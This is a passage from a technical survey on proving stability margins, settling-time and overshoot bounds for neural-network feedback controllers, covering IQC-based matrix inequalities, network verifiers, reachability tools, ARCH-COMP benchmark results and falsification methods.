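Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, show that fragile problems also need a lot of data. They prove that, with enough experiments, no method of learning a linear controller from N recorded experiments can guarantee an average excess cost below

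¼·Tr(H F⁻¹)/N

for every plant close to the nominal one. The matrix H measures how steeply the cost rises when the estimated plant parameters are wrong, and F measures how much information about them each experiment provides.

In their version of Doyle's example, the unknown parameter is the plant's gain, and the control weight and measurement noise both equal σ. As σ approaches zero, H grows in proportion to σ^(−3/2) while F approaches a constant. Reducing σ by a factor of 100 therefore means that about 1,000 times as many experiments are needed for the same excess cost. Giving the policy a longer history of measurements, a common practice in RL, does not avoid the limit. With little data, a fixed robust controller can do better than a learned one. More data can bring the learned controller's cost closer to optimal, but can also bring its margins closer to those of the optimal controller,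 which are small.

*Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR* (2026) studies neural network controllers on a much simpler problem, a plant with one state, x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t). The controller is made of ReLU units and has one slope K for positive states and another for negative ones. The paper proves that training with exact gradients keeps the loop stable, and defines the stability margin as the smaller of the two values of 1 − |a + bK|. In its simulations, which include a network of 500 units, this margin stays above zero throughout training and rises quickly if it starts small.

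This margin measures how fast the state returns to zero, not how large a gain error the loop tolerates. For example, two loops with b = 1 and the same slope for positive and negative states can both have a margin of 0.5 but tolerate different gain errors. With a = 1.2 and K = −0.7, the loop tolerates gains from 0.29 to 3.1 times nominal. With a = 3 and K = −2.5, it tolerates gains only from 0.8 to 1.6 times nominal, or about 2 dB downward and 4 dB upward.

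## Proving stability margins for a neural network in the loop

A designer can make the margin a condition of training, so that the algorithm keeps only networks whose margin it can prove. The proof must cover large signals as well as small ones, so linearisation is not enough. It requires only some inequalities that the nonlinear parts of the network always satisfy, rather than an exact description of the network. Control theorists have derived stability from such inequalities since at least the 1960s.

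### Separating the linear part from the activations

A neural network repeats two operations. It forms weighted sums, which are linear, and it passes each sum through an activation function such as tanh or ReLU, which is not. In *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, Junnarkar and colleagues collect all the activation functions in one block φ and leave everything else in a linear system:

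(ẋₖ, v, ũ) = K·(xₖ, w, y), with w = φ(v).

Here y is the plant's measured output, xₖ is the controller's memory, v and w are the inputs and outputs of the activation functions, and ũ is the control signal. The constant matrix K contains every number that training adjusts.

One block of K, here called W, carries signals between activation functions. In an ordinary layered network each layer feeds only the next, so a computer can work out w one layer at a time. If W also sends signals backwards, w appears on both sides of its own equation, which may have no solution or several. For such implicit networks, *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (Calafiore and El Ghaoui, 2026) shows that the equation has exactly one solution if the largest eigenvalue of |W|, the matrix of absolute values, is below 1. For a layered network this eigenvalue is zero.

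The value of tanh(v) always lies between 0 and v, and so does that of a ReLU. Each activation function therefore satisfies

w(v − w) ≥ 0.

Engineers call this a sector bound, because the graph of the function stays in the sector between the horizontal axis and the line w = v. The proof uses only this bound, so it holds for every function in the sector. This makes the calculation manageable but the result pessimistic.

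### The plant mismatch as a constraint

The disk margin describes the mismatch between plant and model as a complex factor f on the loop, which makes sense only for linear systems. Junnarkar and colleagues rewrite it in terms of signals. For a symmetric disk, the plant receives

u = ũ + wₚ, where wₚ = Δ(vₚ) and vₚ = ũ + wₚ/2.

If Δ simply multiplies its input by a number δ, then u = ũ·(2+δ)/(2−δ), which is the disk formula from the first section. But Δ can also be nonlinear or change with time. The only condition is that its gain is below α, so that for every time T

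∫₀ᵀ (α²vₚ² − wₚ²) dt ≥ 0.

This is an integral quadratic constraint (IQC), an inequality on the integral of a quadratic expression in a block's input and output. A nonlinearity in the plant, such as the sine in a pendulum's equation of motion, can have its own IQC in the same calculation.

### The matrix inequality

With the mismatch and the activation functions set apart, the rest of the closed loop is linear:

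ẋ = Ax + Bw, v = Cx + Dw.

The vector x now holds the states of both plant and controller, while v and w hold the inputs and outputs of the mismatch and all the activation functions. The proof looks for a Lyapunov function V = xᵀXx, which is positive everywhere except at the equilibrium. The controller has the required disk margin if there are a positive definite matrix X and nonnegative multipliers Λₚ and λᵢ such that

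[ AᵀX + XA, XB ; BᵀX, 0 ] + [ C, D ; 0, I ]ᵀ M [ C, D ; 0, I ] ⪯ 0,

where semicolons separate rows of blocks and ⪯ 0 means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. For a plant with one input, the matrix M contains the constraints, weighted by the multipliers:

(v, w)ᵀM(v, w) = Λₚ(α²vₚ² − wₚ²) + 2·Σ λᵢwᵢ(vᵢ − wᵢ).

The first large matrix gives the rate of change of V. Its block AᵀX + XA comes from the state alone, and the two blocks with XB come from the mismatch and the activation functions. The zero is there because V's rate of change has no term in w alone. The matrices on either side of M express v in terms of x and w, so everything is in the same variables.

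Multiplying the inequality by (x, w) on both sides gives dV/dt + (v, w)ᵀM(v, w) ≤ 0. The constraints ensure that the integral of the second term is nonnegative, so V never exceeds its starting value. If the inequality is strict, the state also returns to equilibrium. These results hold for every mismatch within the constraint and for signals of any size.

For a fixed controller and α, the inequality is linear in the unknowns X, Λₚ and λᵢ, so finding them is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem that standard software solves reliably at moderate size. Repeating the search with larger and smaller α gives the largest disk margin that the method can prove.

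### An example small enough to check by hand

Take the unstable plant ẋ = x + u and a network with one activation function, ũ = −3x − tanh(3x). With V = x² and w = tanh(3x), the condition is that

2x(−2x − w + wₚ) + Λₚ(α²vₚ² − wₚ²) + 2λw(3x − w) ≤ 0

for all x, w and wₚ, where vₚ = −3x − w + wₚ/2. The multipliers Λₚ = 0.3 and λ = 0.18 satisfy it for α = 0.95. Other multipliers reach about 0.96, which is the limit of the method for this network.

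Linearised at zero, the network has a gain of 6 and the loop has a disk margin of 1.43, so the loop gain could apparently fall to a sixth of its nominal value without destabilising the loop. For large x, however, tanh levels off and the network's gain falls to 3, so the loop tolerates a reduction only to a third. If an actuator fault cuts the loop gain to a fifth, the linear analysis predicts stability, and small deviations do die away, but any deviation beyond 0.43 grows without limit.

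A disk margin of 0.96 guarantees stability for gains as low as 0.35 of nominal. The true limit is 0.33, so the proof is slightly pessimistic, whereas the linear result is wrong by a factor of two in the unsafe direction. The gap between the proof and the true limit is small here because there is only one activation function. With many, the proof can be much more pessimistic.

### Training only networks with a proof

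Checking a finished network is a convex problem, but designing one is not, because the inequality then contains products of unknowns, such as K with X. Junnarkar and colleagues therefore alternate between training and correction. In each round, their algorithm:

1. takes an ordinary reinforcement learning step to raise the reward
2. searches for X and multipliers that prove the required disk margin, and keeps the network if it finds them
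3. otherwise moves the parameters to a nearby network that has a proof

The third step uses a change of variables that makes the inequality jointly convex in the controller, X and the activation multipliers, with only Λₚ fixed. Solving it yields an X and multipliers for which some network satisfies the inequality. The algorithm then holds these fixed and finds the network that satisfies the inequality and is closest to the trained one. A designer can start from a linear controller that already has the margin.

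The simulated test used a cart carrying an upright flexible rod, one metre long with a small mass at the tip. The controller measured only the tip's position and pushed the cart. The certified network had two internal states and 16 tanh units, and was required to have a disk margin of 0.353. The reward was higher for smaller deviations and forces, with a maximum of 4,000 over a two-second run.

| Controller | Guaranteed disk margin | Mean reward over three training runs |
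|---|---|---|
| Two unconstrained networks | none | about 3,000 each |
| Certified network | 0.353 | about 2,250 |
| Linear controller | 0.353 | about 1,500 |

With the guarantee, the network earned about a quarter less reward than without it, but still 50% more than the linear controller with the same guarantee. These results come from only three runs, and the linear controller was trained by the same procedure, so one designed by an experienced engineer might have scored higher. Some of the lost reward is probably due to the robustness requirement itself. Some may be lost because the proof is conservative and excludes networks that have the margin but fail the test, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

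### What the proof leaves out

The training simulation used the flexible rod, which has four states. The proof used a rigid rod, which has two, to demonstrate designing with a simpler model. The guarantee therefore covers a rigid rod with any mismatch within the disk, and the flexible rod's mismatch is outside it. With the published parameters, a rapid push on the cart moves the flexible tip in the opposite direction to the rigid one, about an eighth as strongly. That is a mismatch of f = −0.13, whereas the disk allows gain factors between 0.70 and 1.43 and phase shifts of up to 20°.

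The certified network controlled the flexible rod well in simulation, but no proof shows that this loop is stable, let alone that it has a margin. In an aircraft this would be a serious omission, because the FAA's circular sets its margins for the structural vibrations that a rigid model leaves out. The proof also does not account for the saturation of the simulated force at 20 N.

The method can be extended to close both gaps. The designer could include the bending motion in the plant model or cover it with another IQC. *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) sets up the more general problem, in which the uncertain block can represent dynamics that a simplified model omits. Its inequality also limits how strongly outside disturbances affect the plant. Either addition makes the inequality harder to satisfy, which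 would probably lower the reward or the margin.

### How the certified margin compares with certification requirements

A required gain margin of a factor g, upwards and downwards, follows from a symmetric disk margin of

α = 2(g − 1)/(g + 1),

and a required phase margin φ follows from

α = 2·tan(φ/2).

| Requirement | α for the gain margin | α for the phase margin | α that guarantees both |
|---|---|---|---|
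| 3 dB and 20° (military, slowest motions at the limit airspeed) | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 4.5 dB and 30° (military, slowest motions at normal speeds) | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 6 dB and 45° (military, middle frequencies at normal speeds) | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 6 dB and 60° (FAA guidance, structural modes) | 0.67 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 8 dB and 60° (military, structural modes at normal speeds) | 0.86 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

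The disk margin α of 0.353 in the cart experiment guarantees a gain margin of 3.1 dB and a phase margin of 20°. This just meets the smallest margins the military table requires and falls well short of the rest. In every row of the table, the phase requirement determines the disk margin needed. Junnarkar and colleagues describe α as a setting that trades reward for robustness, but they report results only for 0.353, so how much reward a network would keep at 0.83 or 1.15 is unknown.

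The true margins may be larger than the guaranteed ones. For the third-order loop from Seiler and colleagues in the first section, the disk margin guarantees a gain increase by a factor of only 1.59, less than half of what the loop tolerates. The certified network might likewise meet a 6 dB requirement even though its proof guarantees only 3 dB. An engineer can check this by linearising the network and computing its separate gain and phase margins. If they are large enough, the applicant has the usual evidence for small signals, and the proof guarantees a smaller margin for large ones.

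The proof also covers more cases than the requirements do, because it allows simultaneous changes in gain and phase, even time-varying ones. Adding filters to the IQC would restrict the mismatch to linear time-invariant systems, which could raise the provable α.

A delay needs separate treatment because at high frequency even a short delay shifts the phase by more than any ordinary disk allows. The engineer has to add an IQC that describes the delay to prove a delay margin for the whole network.

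### Proofs for a limited set of starting states

The cart proof holds from every starting state, but many real loops cannot have such a guarantee. If the plant is unstable and its actuator has a limit, no controller can recover from a large enough deviation. A proof can then cover at most a region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the loop returns to equilibrium.

A limited region also allows tighter sector bounds. If an input v to tanh never exceeds 0.6 in magnitude, the output lies between 0.895v and v, rather than only between 0 and v. In *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020) assume a limit on the inputs to the first layer and use it to calculate limits for each later layer. A semidefinite program then finds a large ellipsoid of states from which the loop returns to equilibrium without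 exceeding the assumed limit. A tighter limit gives better sector bounds but confines the ellipsoid to a smaller space, so Yin et al. try several limits.

They applied this to networks with two layers of 32 tanh units. One balances a pendulum, modeled with two states, and the other keeps a car in its lane at 28 m/s, modeled with four states. The proof for the car holds if the steering actuator differs from its model by up to 10%. That is equivalent to less than 1 dB of gain or about 6° of phase, much less than the margins in the table above.

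For the car, they also added an IQC that limits how fast each activation function can change between time steps. This raised the determinant of P⁻¹, where P is the matrix that defines the ellipsoid, from 3.2 × 10⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁶. The ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of this determinant, so the proved region became about 1.9 times larger. The added IQC requires one extra state in the calculation for every activation function, 64 in all.

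*Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) describes the network more precisely, with polynomial inequalities that apply only within a chosen set. The paper notes that existing implementations of this approach need a second semidefinite program. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) continues this work and also seeks to estimate the region of attraction.

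### Using a neural-network verifier

A verifier can work with the actual activation functions instead of sector bounds. The program α,β-CROWN calculates guaranteed limits on a network's output over a box of inputs. If the limits are too loose to show whether the required property holds, it splits the problem into smaller parts and recalculates the limits for each. The α in its name is unrelated to the disk margin.

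Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, compared this program with the matrix inequality on a pendulum whose motor can barely hold it horizontal. The controller had two internal states and eight ReLU units. During training, the algorithm searched for states that violated the required conditions and used them to correct the controller and a storage function, which plays the role of the Lyapunov function. The verifier then checked the result.

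| Method | Proved region with a disturbance torque | Proved region with ±25% gain uncertainty | Total time for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequality | 0.16 | 0.80 | 2 seconds |
| Verifier, before training | 8.2 | 6.0 | 9 and 21 minutes |
| Verifier, after training | 12.5 | 8.1 | 32 and 115 minutes |

Region sizes are areas in the plane of angle and angular velocity, in rad²/s. The first two rows use the same controller and storage function, so only the method of proof differs. The region proved with the matrix inequality was 51 times smaller than the one proved with the verifier in one case and 7.6 times smaller in the other. An engineer who saw only the smaller region could wrongly conclude that the controller was poor.

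The verifier's uncertainty constraint applies at each instant, so the result covers gains between 0.75 and 1.25 times nominal (−2.5 to +1.9 dB), even if they change with time. It does not cover phase lags or delays, so it is not yet a disk margin. A full disk margin would require IQCs, which the paper leaves to future work. The check also leaves out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, where an engineer would need a separate argument, such as linearisation.

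Other researchers use solvers that decide whether a nonlinear inequality holds throughout a region. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) trains a Lyapunov function that is the sum of a quadratic term and a neural network, then verifies it with such a solver. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) calculates the closed-loop equations from recorded data instead of a conventional plant model. The solver dReal confirmed the stability conditions for a simulated plant with three states, an iron ball held up by a magnet.

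### Networks that are stable by construction

In the methods above, training can produce an unstable controller, so each method needs a check or a correction. The Youla parameterisation avoids this problem for linear plants. It starts with a conventional controller that stabilises the plant and contains a model that predicts the plant's output. A network receives only the difference between the measured and predicted outputs, and its output is added to the control signal.

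If the model is exact, it predicts the effect of the network's output, so this difference depends on disturbances but not on that output. The network is then outside any feedback loop, and the closed loop is stable as long as the network is stable. *Youla-REN* (2021) uses a recurrent equilibrium network (REN), an implicit network with memory whose parameterisation makes it stable for any values of its trainable parameters. Training therefore needs no constraints or semidefinite program.

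This guarantees stability if the model is exact, but it does not guarantee a margin. The parameterisation includes every linear controller that stabilises the plant, including Doyle's fragile one. If the model is wrong, the difference signal contains some of the network's own output, which creates a feedback loop through the network. By the small-gain theorem, that loop stays stable if the network's gain is low enough. The designer can set a limit on a REN's gain to suit the expected model error. A lower limit gives more robustness but leaves the network less freedom to improve performance.

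*Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers* (2022) removes the need for a conventional starting controller and allows nonlinear plants, including plants modelled by neural networks. *Distributed Performance Boosting through Neural Control for Plug-and-Play Networks* (2026) extends construction by design to networks of systems that can join or leave. The gain of the whole network of controllers stays within a prescribed limit at every step of training. In one version, when the connections change, only the controllers whose local coupling limits change need new gain settings.

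### Objections and replies

**Pessimism.** A failed proof does not show that a controller is unsafe, and the pendulum results show how much a coarse method can miss. A successful proof can also give a loose bound. Calafiore and El Ghaoui certify a network with two activation functions on a one-state plant, and their guaranteed upper bound on the cost is 21% above the exact cost. Local sectors, extra IQCs and verifiers all reduce the pessimism but take more computing time. Training with the proof in the loop also helps, because it favours controllers that the method can certify.

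Linear controllers already have proofs, but one reason to take the extra trouble with a neural network is that it can perform better. In one example, the plant is x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) + u(t), where u must stay between −1 and 1 and the starting state is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. A two-unit ReLU network that computes 1.5x, limits it to that range and reverses its sign has an expected total squared deviation of 0.361. Calafiore and El Ghaoui prove that no linear controller that always respects the limit can achieve less than 0.417. The result is correct but narrow, because the network is just a linear controller with a limiter on its output, which engineers have long used without neural networks.

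**Scale.** The published examples are small compared with an aircraft.

| Method | Plant states | Controller | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local sectors, Yin and colleagues | 2 and 4 | 64 tanh units | region of attraction, with 10% actuator error for the car |
| Disk-margin training, Junnarkar and colleagues | 2 | 16 tanh units, 2 internal states | disk margin of 0.353 from any starting state |
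| Neural-network verifier, Junnarkar and colleagues | 2 | 8 ReLU units, 2 internal states | limited region, with 25% gain uncertainty |
| Implicit network, Calafiore and El Ghaoui | 1 | 2 leaky ReLU units | stability and a limit on cost |

For the cart, the matrix X has 10 independent entries. For a flexible aircraft model and a controller with 100 states each, it would have 20,100, and the training algorithm may have to solve for them after every step. The verifier avoids a large matrix, but the number of boxes it has to examine can grow exponentially with the number of states. Controllers that are stable by construction scale better in training. However, *React to Surprises* notes that solving the implicit equations of a large REN at every time step can be slow, and that it is hard to give a REN sparse structures such as convolutions.

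Control networks are usually much smaller than those that process images or language, which makes the problem easier. A model of a single loop also rarely needs to include every state of the aircraft, but the designer then has to account for whatever the model omits, as the cart example shows.

**Dependence on a model.** Each of these proofs, like a classical margin calculation, applies to equations that model the plant, not to the plant itself. A margin is meant to allow for the difference between the model and the plant, and it must be large enough and of the right kind to do so. A proof that uses recorded data instead of a model still depends on how well the data represent the plant.

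The numerical solution also needs checking. Calafiore and El Ghaoui round their solution and recalculate the largest eigenvalue, which is −0.0000223. The proof holds because this value is negative, but slightly coarser rounding could have invalidated it. An applicant can give an authority the rounded matrices, and the authority can check them without repeating the training or trusting the software that found them.

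## Computing guaranteed bounds on settling time and overshoot

The stability proofs in the previous section show that the output returns to its target, but most do not show how quickly it returns or how far it swings past the target. Settling time and overshoot concern the output's value at particular times, so an engineer can write them as formulas that a computer checks. Reachability tools try to prove that such a formula holds for every starting state in a set, and falsification tools search for a starting state or command that violates it.

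### The criteria in temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on signals. A formula combines comparisons, such as y ≤ 12, with "and", "or", "not", "implies" and operators for time. G[a,b] means "at all times from a to b", and F[a,b] means "at some time from a to b". For a step command from zero to r and a test that lasts until time T, the main criteria become:

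- overshoot of at most M: G[0,T] (y ≤ (1 + M)·r)
- settling by time tₛ: G[tₛ,T] (|y − r| ≤ 0.02·r)
- reaching 90% of the target by time tᵣ: F[0,tᵣ] (y ≥ 0.9·r)

If the command starts from a value other than zero, the percentages apply to the size of the step. If the command changes several times, the engineer writes the requirement as an implication that if a step occurs, the output must be inside the band from tₛ seconds later until the next step.

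*Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller* (2026) applies this to an open-source research example. One of its two sets of limits allows 6 s for the rise, 10 s for settling to within 5%, and 10% overshoot. The other doubles both time limits. Once the output crosses one threshold, the rise-time formula requires it to reach a higher one within the time limit. An output that never moves would satisfy this formula, so the settling formula has to rule that case out.

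Car makers and their researchers have collected such formulas in libraries so that engineers do not have to write each one from scratch. *ST-Lib* (Kapinski, Jin and colleagues, 2016) provides templates for characteristic signal shapes, and the engineer fills in the numbers. Engineers can use the library to classify a design's behaviour against those numbers, or to find the worst values that a simulated closed loop produces. *On the Time and Frequency Domain Representations of Signals for CPS Specification* (2026) draws on two published classifications of requirements, one automotive and one aerospace, and lists rise time and settling time among its classes.

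A table in *Shield Synthesis for Real* (2019) lists limits for an engine's fuel controller. In normal operation, overshoot and undershoot must stay below 0.05, with a tighter limit of 0.02 tied to the settling time. The limit is 0.2 in power mode and 0.1 after start-up or a sensor failure.

### Measuring the distance from a violation

An STL formula also has a numerical value for each signal, called its robustness, which is positive if the signal satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. The size of this value is the signal's distance from the limit. In an example from *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024), a signal that must stay below 1.0 takes the values 0.5 and 1.2, so its robustness is −0.2.

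The robustness of an "at all times" requirement is the formula's smallest value over the interval, and that of an "at some time" requirement is its largest. The robustness of two formulas joined with "and" is the smaller of their values, and "not" reverses the sign.

For example, after a 10° step, the output of the antenna motor with actuator lag peaks at 12.54°, falls to 9.34° and then settles. Suppose the output may overshoot by up to 30% and must stay within 2% of the target from 4 s to 10 s.

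- The overshoot limit is 13°, so the robustness of that part is 13 − 12.54 = 0.46°.
- At 4 s the output is still 0.50° below the target, and the band allows 0.20°, so the robustness of the settling part is −0.30°.

The whole requirement has a robustness of −0.30°, so the loop fails. If the requirement allowed 4.5 s for settling, the largest deviation after that would be 0.17°, at about 5.3 s, and the loop would pass by only 0.03°.

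This quantity measures how far one signal stays from a limit, in the signal's own units. Despite its name, it is not a stability margin and does not measure how much the plant may change.

*Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) describes an algorithm that updates an upper and a lower bound on a signal's final robustness as each new value arrives during a simulation. Once the upper bound is negative, no later values can make the signal pass, so the engineer can stop the simulation.

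### Reachability analysis step by step

A single simulation covers a single starting state. Reachability analysis covers a whole set of them, because it calculates with sets of states instead of individual ones. For a digital controller that holds its output constant between samples, it works as follows:

1. The engineer chooses a set of initial states, such as every pitch angle within 5° of the reference combined with every pitch rate up to 1° per second.
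2. The software calculates guaranteed limits on the network's output over that set.
3. It solves the plant's equations over one sampling period for every state in the set and every control signal within the limits. This gives a set that contains every state the plant can pass through during the period.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 from the set at the end of the period, until it reaches time T.

If y stays below (1 + M)·r in all of these sets, no trajectory from the initial set can overshoot by more than M. If all the sets from tₛ onwards lie inside the band, every trajectory settles by tₛ. Both conclusions also hold between samples, where a coarse simulation could miss a peak.

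Formulas with "at some time" need more care, because different trajectories may reach the target at different moments. The simplest sufficient check is whether the entire reachable set lies inside the target at one moment. For linear systems, *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) converts the formula into a related logic that software can evaluate directly on the reachable sets. That method does not cover loops that contain a nonlinear network.

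### Why the bounds loosen

The calculated sets are usually larger than the true ones, and the excess can grow with every step. Suppose the plant is x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), the network computes approximately u = −0.5x, and x starts anywhere between −1 and 1. The true range halves at each step. If the software keeps only the limits on u, which are ±0.5, and ignores how u depends on x, it must include the case where x = 1 and u = 0.5, so its range for the next state is ±1.5. After ten steps the calculated range is about ±58, while the true one is about ±0.001.

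Current tools avoid this by tracking how the output depends on the state. They might enclose the network's output between the two lines u = −0.5x ± 0.05. A range of ±w then becomes ±(0.5w + 0.05), so the sequence is 1, 0.55, 0.33, 0.21, 0.16, approaching 0.1. The bound now shrinks, but the software could never prove that the state settles into a range narrower than ±0.1.

Splitting the initial set into smaller pieces tightens the bounds, because the lines fit the network more closely over a small range. It also takes more computing time, since cutting each of four state variables into ten slices gives 10,000 separate calculations. A nonlinear plant adds further errors, because the software has to enclose a curved set in a shape it can store. Errors carry over from each period to the next.

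### From a finite test to permanent settling

Reachability analysis covers a system's behavior only up to a finite time T. If T is 10 s, a proof that the output stays within 2% of its target from 8 s to 10 s does not rule out a slowly growing oscillation that leaves this band a minute later.

An invariant set, a set of states that no trajectory leaves once it has entered, closes this gap. If the reachable set at some moment lies inside an invariant set, and every state in the invariant set keeps the output inside the band, then the output stays settled as long as the command and the model remain the same. The Lyapunov functions of the previous section provide such sets.

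The reachability calculation can sometimes supply one too. If the set at a later sampling instant lies inside the set at an earlier one, all later trajectories stay within the sets already computed. In the example above, the range is ±0.16 after four steps and ±0.13 after five. The state therefore stays within ±0.16 from the fourth step on, and so remains within a band of ±0.2 permanently. If the controller has memory, the set has to include that memory as well as the plant's state.

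### Results from the ARCH-COMP competition

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition for software that verifies or tests control systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth edition of the competition's category for neural network controllers. CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach took part, all running on the same 64-core server. CROWN-Reach extends α,β-CROWN, the network verifier from the previous section, to closed loops.

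The table covers the twelve benchmarks, two of which appear twice because their variants gave different results. "Verified" means the tool proved the requirement for the entire initial set, unless otherwise noted.

| Benchmark | Plant states | Hidden layers × units | Time covered | Verified by | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 5 s | all four | 0.1 to 3 s |
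| Cart with rotating weight, staying within limits | 4 | 3 layers | 20 s | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach | 3 to 66 s |
| Cart with rotating weight, reaching a target | 4 | 3 × 20 | 5 s | all four | 0.04 to 7 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 10 s | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach | 7 to 11 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 3, plus last advisory | nine networks, 5 × 20 | 10 s | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach, for some climb rates | under 0.4 s |
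| Single pendulum | 2 | not given | 1 s | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach | 0.6 to 4 s |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | not given | 1 s | CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach | 1 and 14 min |
| Airplane | 12 | not given | 2 s | none (requirement violated) | |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 3 s | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach | 3 to 7 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s | CORA, CROWN-Reach | 33 s and 58 min |
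| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s | none | |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | all four | 2 to 33 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | CORA, CROWN-Reach | 7 and 2 min |
| Cart and pole | 4 | not given | 10 s | CORA, for a smaller initial set | 4 min |

The cart and pole has the most literal settling requirement. The cart starts within 0.1 m of the middle of its rail and the pole within 0.1 rad of upright. From 8 s to 10 s, the position, angle and angular velocity must all stay within ±0.001, which is 1% of the largest initial position and angle. CORA proved this only with each state's initial range cut to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume. No other tool verified it. The controller acts every 0.02 s, so the software must bound the network's output 500 times in a row, and Sasaki and colleagues suspect that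 most tools fail because of this high frequency.

The quadrotor must climb to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and remain there. Its initial altitude can be anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, and its initial horizontal position and velocities vary over equally wide ranges. This requirement combines settling with an overshoot limit, though it sets no separate settling time. The network updates its control output 50 times in 5 s. CORA verified the requirement in 33 s, while CROWN-Reach took almost an hour because it split the initial set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only with an initial set a hundred times narrower in each dimension.

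The bounds loosen most for spacecraft docking. The loop appears stable in simulation, but CORA's reachable set grows explosively over the 40 s. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the requirement, a speed limit that rises linearly with the distance to the other spacecraft. Speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares, so the requirement is nonlinear in the state's velocity and position components. JuliaReach proved that the requirement holds for half the initial range of velocities.

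How the designer trains the network can matter as much as the choice of tool. The two navigation controllers have the same size and task, but the designers trained one on sets of states instead of single states. CORA verified that one in 2.3 s and needed 412 s for the other.

The tools also found that the airplane controller breaks its limits within seven control periods from one corner of the initial set, and that the second double-pendulum controller fails too. CORA first checks random simulations for violations, then confirms any it finds with a set calculation, because rounding errors make an ordinary simulation unreliable as proof.

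Progress over the past year was mostly in speed. The list of verified and violated cases hardly changed from 2025, but JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

### Falsification

When engineers cannot prove that a loop meets a bound, they can search for a violation instead. A falsification tool describes the command signal or the starting state by a few numbers, such as the levels of a command with three constant segments. It simulates the loop, calculates the robustness and uses the result to choose new numbers that might lower it. A negative robustness means the tool has found a violation.

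*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight such tools. Each tool had ten trials per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per trial. Some tools fit a fast approximate model to the simulations and search that model, some use reinforcement learning, and GLLMPro uses a large language model to propose inputs based on earlier attempts. ForeSee addresses a weakness of robustness. When a formula combines engine speed in revolutions per minute with vehicle speed, the larger engine speed values can mask the smaller vehicle speed values.

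A neural network controls the position of a levitating magnet, following a reference that varies between 1 and 3. Whenever the error exceeds 0.005 plus 3% of the reference, it must fall back within that limit in at most 2 s and stay there for at least 1 s. The controller does not meet this settling requirement. With three-segment commands, every tool that attempted the requirement found a violation in all ten trials, and purely random inputs also produced one in every trial, after 277 simulations on average.

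Violations are rarer with a tolerance of 4% instead of 3%. Random inputs found a violation in four of the ten trials, GLLMPro in all ten, and Ψ-TaLiRo in none. An engineer who had used only Ψ-TaLiRo could have concluded that the controller was acceptable. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Ψ-TaLiRo, which shared its 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for the same model.

The engine fuel controller, which is not a neural network, shows how much the search method can matter. Its error must stay below 0.008 from 1 s to 5 s after a sudden large throttle movement. Testing random inputs found no violation in ten trials totaling 15,000 simulations, while GLLMPro needed 1.3 simulations on average to find one. The benchmark is public and the prompts keep its original signal names, so the language model may have been trained on it, but that would not invalidate the violations.

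A failed search therefore shows only that the tool found no violation among the inputs it tried. It does not cover commands of another shape, such as one with ten segments instead of three. The hardest case in the competition is a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent network. Its pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from 30 s to 35 s, and no tool found a violation. The controller may be correct, or violations may be rare.

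The Part-X algorithm in Ψ-TaLiRo estimates what fraction of the possible inputs violates the requirement, with a 95% confidence interval. For the condenser, the interval's upper limit is 0.000027 with piecewise constant inputs. Such limits shouldn't be taken literally, because in the same table Part-X reports an upper limit of zero for a requirement on a chain of five cars, even though it found violations in all ten trials. The violating inputs presumably make up too small a share of the input space to show up in the estimate, but a certified controller has to handle them too.

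Falsification can also help engineers choose the limits in a requirement. Jin, Donzé and colleagues start with a simulation model of the closed loop and a template whose numbers are blank, such as "the overshoot is at most c". Their algorithm proposes values, searches for a counterexample and revises the values until it finds none. The resulting limits describe the controller's behavior in the model, which may be worse than the application requires. If the search misses a counterexample, the limits are too optimistic.

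### Which certification criteria these methods reach

Reachability analysis suits requirements that fix the size of a disturbance, an error band and a time. The attitude-hold requirement in MIL-F-9490D is one of them. For a fighter's pitch angle after a 5° disturbance, it becomes

G[3,T] (|θ − θ_ref| ≤ 0.5°).

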